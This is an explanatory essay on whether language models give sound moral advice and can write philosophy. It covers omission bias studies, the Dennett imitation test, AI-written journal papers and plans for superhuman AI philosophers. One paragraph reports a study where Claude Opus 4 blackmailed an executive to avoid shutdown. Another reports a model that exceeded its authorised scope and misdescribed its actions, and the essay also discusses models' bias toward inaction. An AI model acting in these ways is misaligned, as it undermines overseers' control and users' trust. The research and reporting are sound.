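Something like this may have happened to Appiah. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than he did, which could partly explain its higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar argument about an earlier study, in which people compared ChatGPT's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. People's preferences can also depend on whether they know the source of the advice, which doesn't affect whether the advice is correct. Meincke and colleagues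 showed two further groups the same pairs of answers, and participants chose the human expert 53.2% of the time when labels revealed the source, compared with 46.3% when they didn't.

The difficulty remains when the raters are experts. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated replies to 50 online requests for advice about well-being. They rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the best human comments, but GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every dimension. GPT-5 had agreed much more closely than GPT-4o with Cooper about the quality of arguments. Perhaps judging arguments well doesn't help much with giving advice, or perhaps the raters were responding to something other than the quality of the advice.

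The clearest evidence comes from questions that have right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 puzzles about topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. Without telling participants, they instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

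These puzzles were so hard that students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, when guessing would have got 50%. People might therefore do better on moral questions they understand, but someone who takes a model's advice about a dying parent rarely finds out whether it was correct.

Ratings can still reveal obvious faults. If GPT-4 had regularly recommended cruelty, the pastors and the rabbi on the expert panel would presumably have noticed. The Ethicist studies support the modest conclusion that models' advice reads as well as a respected columnist's. Researchers can look for subtler faults by checking whether the advice is consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

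### One dilemma in different wordings

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use a dilemma about a driver who hits a deer and leaves it badly injured in the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. Each version allows two questions about the same choice, one in which "yes" means acting and one in which "yes" means leaving things alone. Here is how three drivers would answer:

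| The friend | Question | Wants the deer's suffering to end | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is waiting | Will you tell your friend to go ahead? | Yes | No | No |
| Is waiting | Will you keep your friend waiting? | No | Yes | No |
| Is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| Is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

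The first driver's answers always lead to a quick death for the deer. The second driver leaves it to suffer if the friend is waiting, but lets it die if the friend is about to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for inaction even when acting would lead to the same result. The third driver's choice changes with the wording of the question, even though the situation is the same. Asked whether to tell the waiting friend to go ahead, this driver says no, so the deer suffers. Asked whether to keep the friend waiting, the driver also says no, which means the deer should die.

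Vanessa Cheung, Maier and Falk Lieder looked for both biases in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). According to Dolan, their first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas about matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

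The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again favoured inaction, and they also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People's answers stayed relatively stable. The third study used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a roommate, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again, but the human participants showed neither.

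Philosophers' answers to the disease problem also changed with the wording, but ordinary people answered the same dilemmas as the models more consistently. In tests by Oh and Demberg, even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements.

A preference for inaction isn't always a mistake. Some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with this view could refuse to order the deer's death without feeling obliged to prevent it. The models' preference is harder to defend this way, because it also appeared when acting broke no moral rule. The preference for "no" has no comparable defence. "Should I keep my friend waiting?" and "Should I tell my friend to go ahead?" are about the same decision, and an adviser who answers no to both hasn't given any advice.

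### Newer models

The models in those studies are now old. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, including the more recent Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3, on 218 dilemmas like the one about the deer. They asked only the first and third questions in the table, so a model that answers "no" to both could have either bias. Answering "yes" to both is inconsistent in the opposite direction. A model that answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other favours the same outcome both times.

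| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |

Random answers would favour the same outcome half the time, so the small Gemma model did worse than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, but nearly all of its inconsistent answers were pairs of "no". GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested, answered "yes" twice slightly more often than "no" twice. The lean towards inaction therefore depends on the dilemmas as well as the model.

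These dilemmas were unusually hard. A model had answered each one according to five ethical theories, and Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both questions an average of 30% of the time on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random selection. The test had no human participants and didn't include the leading models of late 2026, so it can't show whether the best current models are more consistent than people.

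The researchers had required a bare "yes" or "no", whereas most users get an answer with reasons. When they allowed or required reasoning, the averages for the eight models changed:

| Instructions | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
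| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step removed the average lean towards inaction, since the models then said "yes" both times as often as they said "no" both times. But they still contradicted themselves on 28% of the dilemmas, down from 36%, so much of the improvement in the first column came from replacing one kind of inconsistency with another.

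Arguing the opposite, as a good philosopher might, made the models worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a cautious answer may use its reasoning to rationalise that answer. The more successful instructions had the models reason before answering. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that encouraging philosophers to reflect didn't make them more consistent about trolley cases, though they didn't ask the philosophers to answer first.

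### Where the biases come from

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version Meta had trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version trained on the results of psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and answering "no". Maier concludes that these biases came from trying to make the model behave as Meta and its users wanted.

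This is plausible, because a chatbot that declines to recommend anything drastic will seldom upset anyone. But the comparison covers only one family of models. A base model may also answer such questions erratically, and random answers would show no bias, so its lack of bias doesn't show that it had better judgement.

If Maier is right, asking people to rate advice won't solve the problem and could make it worse. A rater who sees one sensible, cautious answer about the deer can't tell that the model would have recommended the opposite if the friend had already been about to act.

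### How ethics professors behave

In the same studies, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did to questions such as whether to save water in a drought or give money to someone needier. But a model loses nothing by recommending a donation. Giving good answers is different from behaving well, and researchers have also studied whether the two go together in human experts.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. Eating meat produced the most striking results:

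| Group | Thought it bad to eat mammals regularly | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the differences in what the groups had eaten were small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of the eight issues.

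Some measures didn't depend on what professors said about themselves. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that looked like questions from students, and each group answered about 60% of them. In an earlier study, they checked public voting records and found that ethicists voted about as often as other professors. Schwitzgebel also searched library catalogues and found that obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy, though students may have taken some of them.

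Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most matters. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people, including ethicists, aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, but sees her colleagues ordering steak, concludes that she can order it too and still be a decent person. Moral arguments can still affect behaviour. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues assigned students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students in the meat classes and stayed at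 52% among the others.

So expertise in ethics predicts little about how people behave, at least for the ordinary behaviour in these studies. This makes the human baseline low, and it means that better answers from a model would be weak evidence of better behaviour, unless answers and actions are more closely connected in models than in ethics professors.

### Stated values and choices in models

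Models' stated values also seem to be only loosely connected to their choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied between models and situations.

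*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on a standard questionnaire about moral values with the advice they gave on dilemmas involving those values. The researchers had GPT-4o judge which action each piece of advice supported. A model that scored high on loyalty, for example, should tend to advise loyalty. But the scores were a poor guide to what the models did in such practical tasks, and some correlations were negative.

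Multiple-choice answers and advice are only text about what someone might do. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to testing conduct by letting models send emails at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they sent the message, so their failure was not due to a lack of moral knowledge.

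Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions to users inaccurately.

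Greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee dependable conduct, and in this case it may have contributed to the problem. A model that keeps trying to get around obstacles has more opportunity to do something nobody authorised than one that gives up at the first. Human employees also exceed their authority and misreport their work, so a fair comparison would have to give people and models the same tasks, permissions and incentives to misbehave.

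## Machine-written philosophy judged by philosophers

Giving people and models the same task is easier when the task is to answer a philosophical question in writing. Philosophers can then judge the answers, preferably without knowing who wrote them.

### The Dennett experiment

In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, then one of the world's best-known living philosophers. This further training was meant to make the model's output resemble his writing. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023) describes the work.

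The researchers also wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. One was about what a self is and how people come to think they have one. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words. The researchers then collected four answers to each question from the model.

The researchers rejected a machine answer if it was more than five words shorter than Dennett's, discussed Dennett in the third person, or might have caused offence. They discarded at most two answers for each of eight questions, but for two questions that Dennett had answered at length, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable answers to each. They never rejected an answer for being bad philosophy. When someone generates 50 answers and shows only the best, the result also reflects their own judgement, and many impressive examples of machine writing from that period probably involved some selection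 of this kind.

Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the four machine answers and tried to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Group | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 48% |
| Ordinary online participants | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80%. A score of 51% sounds like tossing a coin, but it is much better than that, because there were five answers to choose from. Suppose readers are $v$ times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any particular machine answer. Then

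$$P(\text{picks Dennett from five}) = \frac{v}{v+4} \qquad P(\text{picks Dennett from two}) = \frac{v}{v+1}$$

A score of 51% makes $v$ about 4.2, so an expert choosing between Dennett's answer and a single machine answer would be right about 81% of the time. For ordinary participants the figure is about 56%. The conversion is rough, but it shows that the experts could usually tell Dennett's answer from a machine's.

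More recent tests in other subjects have had mixed results. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. According to the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), university lecturers who read excerpts resembling German theses recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

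### Hard to tell apart, but not necessarily right

A perfect imitation of Dennett would repeat any mistakes he made. Dennett thought free will was compatible with determinism. If Tomas, the student who defended van Inwagen's argument, is right, Dennett was wrong about this.

A test of imitation can also penalise answers that are better than the original author's. Chess programs play moves that no grandmaster would find, which makes them easier to tell from human players. Similarly, if a model's answer had repaired a gap in one of Dennett's arguments, an expert might have judged from the repair that Dennett hadn't written it.

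Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose their test as an indirect measure of philosophical quality because quality is difficult to measure directly. They accept that such tests mean little for brief and unsophisticated texts. The answers in their own test were about a paragraph long, which is enough room to state a view in Dennett's manner but hardly enough to argue for it, raise the best objection and reply. A model could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to write a philosophy paper.

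Some leading models correctly identified the author type of every physics proposal, so there was evidently something recognizable about the AI-written ones. That doesn't show the AI-written proposals were bad, because a good proposal can also have a recognizable style.

### How philosophers' opinions have moved

In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) examined whether philosophers found models useful. They interviewed 21 philosophers from 14 American departments for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those who had barely used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview on a philosophical topic of their choice.

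Some of the philosophers thought models could help with teaching undergraduates or getting to know a new topic, but none thought models could reliably help with the difficult part of their work. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". They commonly complained that the models stayed neutral and discussed ideas in the abstract. They also complained that the models waited for instructions and showed no curiosity, which is little use to someone who hasn't yet worked out what to ask.

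The philosophers wanted a model to be more like a good colleague. Many said their ideas came from conversation, and that a good partner listens charitably but also develops an idea further than the person who proposed it. A model that declines to take sides can't do much of this. But these complaints are mostly about how developers had trained chatbots to behave, and a bland manner doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

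*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a longer study, in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as the models improved. The scholars gave interviews about AI in philosophical discussion, rated their own familiarity with it, and assessed philosophical responses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The philosophers at first resisted language models, then accepted them as a tool, and finally criticized them on more principled grounds. They increasingly recognized the models' formal competence, but they also became stricter about what counted as philosophical thinking, which they now tied to understanding, embodiment and responsibility. Yet in the blind assessments, they credited AI responses with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

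Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says this could be because the participants stubbornly changed their standards. Meng and colleagues suggest that the study made the participants think harder about what philosophy is. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

The participants weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since someone can think that a chess program found a brilliant move and still deny that it understands chess. Whether a lack of embodied experience makes models' answers worse depends on why the experience matters. If a participant thinks it matters because people who have felt pain write more accurately about it, then readers should be able to find the mistakes in what models write about pain without knowing who wrote it. If it matters for some other reason, such as what philosophy does for the person who practises it, then its absence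 doesn't make a model's answers less correct.

### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026 the leading journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains how he and Claude produced it. He compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. The journal lists Goldstein as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

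Both Goldstein and the journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described the publication as an experiment. The journal ended it within weeks. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the editors decided to prohibit AI-authored content after philosophers discussed the article online. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals identify and credential talented researchers as well as spread new knowledge, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers.

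That argument is about what journals are for. It would apply with more force if Claude's article were excellent, because a bad machine-written article would never earn anybody a credential.

The article is hard to interpret as evidence about Claude's abilities. It shows that an expert working with a model can produce a publishable paper in which the model wrote most of the text, but not what Claude would have written without Goldstein. He chose the thesis, and choosing one that is new and defensible is a large part of writing a philosophy paper. He also caught the errors, which someone who knew less about the subject might have missed.

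### Could models write most of what journals publish?

Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), published in December, takes its title from a quoted claim. Some of the argument in the comments was about brainteasers. One commenter posted a transcript of an OpenAI reasoning model struggling with variations on well-known puzzles. Another thought that companies patch their models whenever a failure becomes famous, so only new puzzles make a fair test.

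The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has made a claim that is closer to what philosophers do for a living: models can produce most of what philosophy journals publish. This could mean that a model's papers are usually good enough to publish. It could also mean that for most published papers, a model could produce something as good if someone let it try often enough. These are very different claims. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being publishable, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts is publishable is

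$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 50$, the model has about a 92% chance of producing at least one publishable paper, even though 95% of its papers are bad. Somebody would still have to read all 50 and recognize the good one.

The weaker claim is fairly plausible, partly because many published papers have modest aims. If Chalmers is right that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise of an opponent's argument without having to accept anything very implausible, then many papers can be written that pick a premise, deny it and explain why the consequences are acceptable. A model that can draw on the literature on van Inwagen's argument has plenty of premises to choose from. It is much harder to invent an argument that everyone else has to answer, as van Inwagen did.

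Journal editors mostly see weaker work. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says they receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, and Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that some journals have been flooded with them. This doesn't refute Weisberg, since many people who submit such papers presumably spent little time on them, and the papers reflect those people's standards more than what a model can do with careful guidance. Strohmaier still expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

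Critics can also accept Weisberg's claim but deny that it matters much. In one of the 49 replies to *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter 2026), a reader who uses AI for other problems doubts that it can help with psychological and social liberation, which the reader thinks people have to achieve by thinking for themselves. On this view, a journal full of excellent machine-written papers would miss the point of philosophy. But people who want to know whether an argument is sound could still use the papers.

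Even if Weisberg's claim is true on the strong reading, that wouldn't make models reliable guides to the truth. Journals publish papers by both compatibilists and incompatibilists, and these can't all be right. A referee who recommends a paper usually means that it makes an interesting and competent case, and often doesn't believe its conclusion. Disagreement among philosophers limits how accurate they can be, and the same limits would apply to a model whose papers matched the average published one. Acceptance may also be weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it used to be, since Weinberg reports that some referee reports are now AI-written too.

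### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

In a discussion of the journal *Ethics*' policy on AI, the philosopher Ángel Pinillos imagined a medical journal rejecting a paper that contains the cure for a deadly disease because an AI wrote it. That would be a terrible mistake, and he asked why philosophy should be different. Bloom adds in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?* that scholars who could improve a paper by using AI would be irresponsible not to. He would measure improvement by having experts blindly compare versions written with and without AI. Some philosophers replied that their subject is more like a conversation or a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the answer to today's Wordle.

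Eric Schwitzgebel, who also worked on the Dennett experiment, objects on different grounds. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* presents his argument that a human expert's authorship is evidence about evidence. Authorship doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, but readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need some indication of which papers deserve attention. Schwitzgebel thinks an expert's careful choice of words is a reason to take them seriously, even if a model would have produced exactly the same text.

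Bayes' theorem shows how this works. Each time a paper passes a check, the odds that it is good change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{passes the check} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{passes the check} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose 40% of experts' papers are good, compared with 5% of AI-written ones. A quick read passes 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, while strict refereeing passes 80% of good papers and only 2% of bad ones. The chance that a paper is good is then:

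| Author | Before any check | If it passes a quick read | If it passes strict refereeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| Language model | 5% | 17% | 68% |

With these invented numbers, a sensible reader who looked quickly at both papers would finish the expert's and stop reading the model's, even if both had made the same impression.

The philosopher Dale Miller replied that the author's identity matters much less once a paper has appeared in *Ethics*, because publication there is such strong evidence of quality by itself. In the last column, refereeing narrows the relative gap between the two papers and makes both worth reading, which partly supports him. Another commenter thought that published papers vary greatly in quality even at top journals. If so, refereeing is less strict than assumed in these numbers, and the author's identity matters more.

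Schwitzgebel also worries about people who generate a text and then approve it. He thinks it is easy to accept a word that is roughly right, when an expert writing the sentence from scratch would have chosen a better one without necessarily knowing why. When Claude continued one commenter's half-written paper, the commenter found some passages hard to follow and had no confidence that they made sense. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage would reward the effort.

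Matthew Braham answered with an analogy like Pinillos's. He argued that people would want to read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they should also want to read an AI's convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes in the brain come with experience. Doctors and mathematicians could check the answers in these analogies, so they wouldn't have to trust the author. But a reader convinced by an argument about consciousness may have missed a mistake in it. The source matters more when readers can check less, so Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger for philosophy than for medicine or mathematics.

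But his argument can't show that models are bad at philosophy, because its premise is that human experts currently think "differently and better". Another commenter challenged both parts of that premise. If 40% of AI-written papers were good, the two rows of the table would be identical, and if the share were higher, a reader short of time should prefer the AI-written ones.

The relevant share also depends on what people submit. Because generating a paper costs almost nothing, careless users can send journals hundreds of bad ones, and the average AI-written submission could get worse even as the best ones improve. So Weisberg could be right about what models can produce, and Schwitzgebel could still be right that editors should be suspicious of AI-written papers.

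### Finding out who wrote a paper

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording, but thinks requiring human authorship raises a practical problem. Without a public way to verify who wrote a text, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and judge for themselves whether it sounds human. This might hurt an unknown author with an unusual style, while a famous one would get the benefit of the doubt.

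*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) reports on a preprint claiming that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it, and can often name the person. In the preprint, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 56% of private peer reviews. If this is right, journals could enforce a ban on AI-written papers, but the same models would threaten anonymous refereeing, because an editor or referee could use them to identify the person who wrote a submission.

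Other philosophers would let journals accept AI-written work if a human sponsors it. Requiring a sponsor would limit the number of submissions and give editors somebody to hold responsible. It would also restore some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants, if the sponsor has checked the argument properly. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes an ambition to build systems that supply "philosophy on demand", and sponsorship might suit those systems too. Editors of philosophy journals and academic presses will discuss a common approach to AI at a conference in New York in April 2027.

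### The AI Philosophy Competition

According to *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026), Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell have organized a competition to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that is transparent to philosophers. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they had produced it.

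The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and at least nine other philosophers. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants who use creative methods. Forethought Research is funding the competition. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

AI agents may enter too, but each needs a human custodian who gives a real name and email address. The custodian can handle the correspondence without counting as the essay's author. This is a smaller role than a sponsor would have at a journal, because the rule doesn't require the custodian to vouch for the argument. The rule was an obstacle for an agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and emailed Weinberg about the problem.

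The methodology reports could be as informative as the essays. They may show whether a winning entrant supplied the thesis, as Goldstein did, and how many drafts the entrant threw away. If someone generated 500 essays and entered the best three, a prize would be good evidence that the model can sometimes write well, but weak evidence that its next essay would be good.

The competition has no category for essays written by people, so it won't provide a human baseline. The judges could say that the winner would deserve publication in a good journal, but they will know that AI wrote most of it, which may make some of them harsher or more generous. The organizers could address this by mixing in unpublished essays by philosophers and having the judges score everything blind.

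A disappointing result might be easier to interpret than an impressive one, because entrants could choose their own topics, guide the model and discard its failures. If a dozen experienced philosophers still found the best essays weak, it would be hard to argue that models can write most of what journals publish, unless the prizes were too small to attract people who know how to get good philosophy out of a model.

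## Plans for AI that outdoes human philosophers

The competition's prizes will go to essays by models that exist in 2026, but Bentham's Bulldog is more interested in later systems and whether people could trust them with decisions that depend on philosophy. The blogger gives a rough 60% chance that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate has no date and doesn't cover whether anyone will actually build such a system. The blogger rates current models' answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students.

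### Reasons for optimism

Philosophers need few experiments. Someone with a new theory about Newcomb's problem only has to think and talk, without waiting for laboratory results as a chemist would. If AI systems can eventually do a year's thinking in an afternoon, philosophy could therefore speed up more than chemistry. Bentham's Bulldog offers this only as a reason to expect quick progress, since a system with bad judgement would also make mistakes faster.

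The blogger's next and more important argument is that developers who aim directly at clear thinking should be able to do better than evolution, which didn't select for it. People already know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they have moved too far away for us to see, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of great age. The blogger thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, for example that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is false. Our ancestors gained a general ability to reason even though evolution selected them for having children, not for getting such questions right.

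This shows that unverifiable knowledge is possible, but the best examples are claims that hardly anyone doubts. The blogger also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. The question is how likely heads is when she wakes. The blogger says one third, but many philosophers say one half and could make the same argument for their answer. At most one side has the knowledge it claims, even though evolution gave both the same sort of brain.

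One worry is that people may know moral truths only because those truths depend on their attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that such dependence can't explain knowledge about whether God exists or about the nature of time. And if morality consists of what people would value under ideal conditions, it should be easier for AI to discover, because it is then a matter of facts about people. Another worry is that a system that has never felt pain might not see what is bad about it. The blogger answers that models pick up human intuitions from human writing and already describe pointless agony as bad, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, developers should build conscious AI to do the moral thinking. Developers would then need a way to tell whether the AI was conscious.

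The blogger also expects very advanced AI to design new methods for doing philosophy. That is plausible, but the blogger concedes that designing such a method might already require the ability to answer unverifiable questions.

Even if none of this works, Bentham's Bulldog expects models to be somewhat sharper than the best human philosophers. The blogger thinks these models would make sensible decisions but probably miss most of the future's potential value, because they would disagree about the hardest questions as much as philosophers do now.

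### The ladder plan

It is easier to recognise that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy as good as his. If people can generally recognise better work than they can produce, they could train a model to be better at philosophy than they are. In what the blogger calls the escalating ladder plan, human philosophers grade a model's reasoning, and developers adjust the model until it outperforms most human philosophers. That model then grades its successor, which grades the next, and so on. At every stage, the graders judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, unless it is so absurd that the reasoning must have gone wrong.

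Grading errors can accumulate. Suppose each round of grading has a 95% chance of being sound, meaning that the new model really is better at philosophy and hasn't merely learned to impress its grader. If one unsound round spoils everything after it, the chance that the model is still sound after ten rounds is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Correction between rounds would help, but how much depends on what gets corrected. Developers might catch a bad round before the next one begins. Alternatively, a later round might repair a fault that it inherited. If each round has a 20% chance of doing so, and $s_n$ is the chance that the model is sound after round $n$, then

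$$s_{n+1} = 0.95\,s_n + 0.20\,(1 - s_n)$$

| Correction | Sound after 10 rounds | Sound after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8% |
| Developers catch four in five bad rounds before the next begins | 90% | 61% |
| Each round has a 20% chance of repairing an inherited fault | 81% | 80% |

Catching bad rounds early works better than repairs at first, but it only slows the decline in the model's chance of being sound. Repairs stop the decline, keeping that chance at 80% or higher.

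A fault has to be repaired by a person or tool that doesn't share it. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this at any stage. On the ladder, the human philosophers might manage it for a few rounds, but by the tenth they may be unable to follow the arguments. A model that overrates fluent writing will also tend to train a successor that writes fluently and has the same bias. A 20% chance of repair in every round is therefore probably too optimistic.

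Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of models and trusting them where they agree. This would expose a fault found in only one line, but not a fault that all the lines had learned from the same books and websites.

The lines might also never converge. The blogger admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers. Since the graders reward skill, a ladder could produce brilliant versions of Ines and Tomas who still disagree about free will. The blogger hopes that enough competence would eventually reveal which of them is right, as it does in biology about whether evolution happened. But biologists had fossils as evidence, and human philosophers have been getting more sophisticated about free will for a long time without agreeing.

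### Shulman's plan

The plan that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many highly capable systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to simplicity versus fitting every piece of data. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best performers philosophical questions and trust the answers.

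This has a big advantage over the ladder, because the facts determine the test results and nobody has to recognise good philosophy. But the test can reward only the rules that affect those results.

Suppose systems A and B reason identically whenever a proof or an observation bears on a question. When neither does, A adopts the simplest principle that explains most human judgements and rejects the judgements that conflict with it, while B never gives up a judgement that nearly everyone shares. The developers give both systems 1,000 checkable questions. Proofs or observations bear on all of them, so the systems reason identically and each gets 940 right. Then the developers ask whether a sheriff may frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. A answers yes because its principle is to produce the most happiness, and B answers no because nearly everyone judges the framing wrong.

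Another million questions of the same kind wouldn't break the tie. In practice, random variation would probably give one system 943 and the other 940, and developers who picked the higher-scoring system would be choosing a moral theory more or less at random. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, but a combination of A and B would be split on the sheriff.

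Asking A and B about unsettled mathematical conjectures might help. Mathematicians often have a strong sense of whether a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Developers could record the systems' answers and wait for proofs. Neither system would have a proof to go on, so their different rules would apply. If B did better, that would be a reason to trust widely shared intuitions about mathematics. It would be a reason to trust such intuitions about sheriffs only if moral intuitions are reliable in the same way, which can't be checked either.

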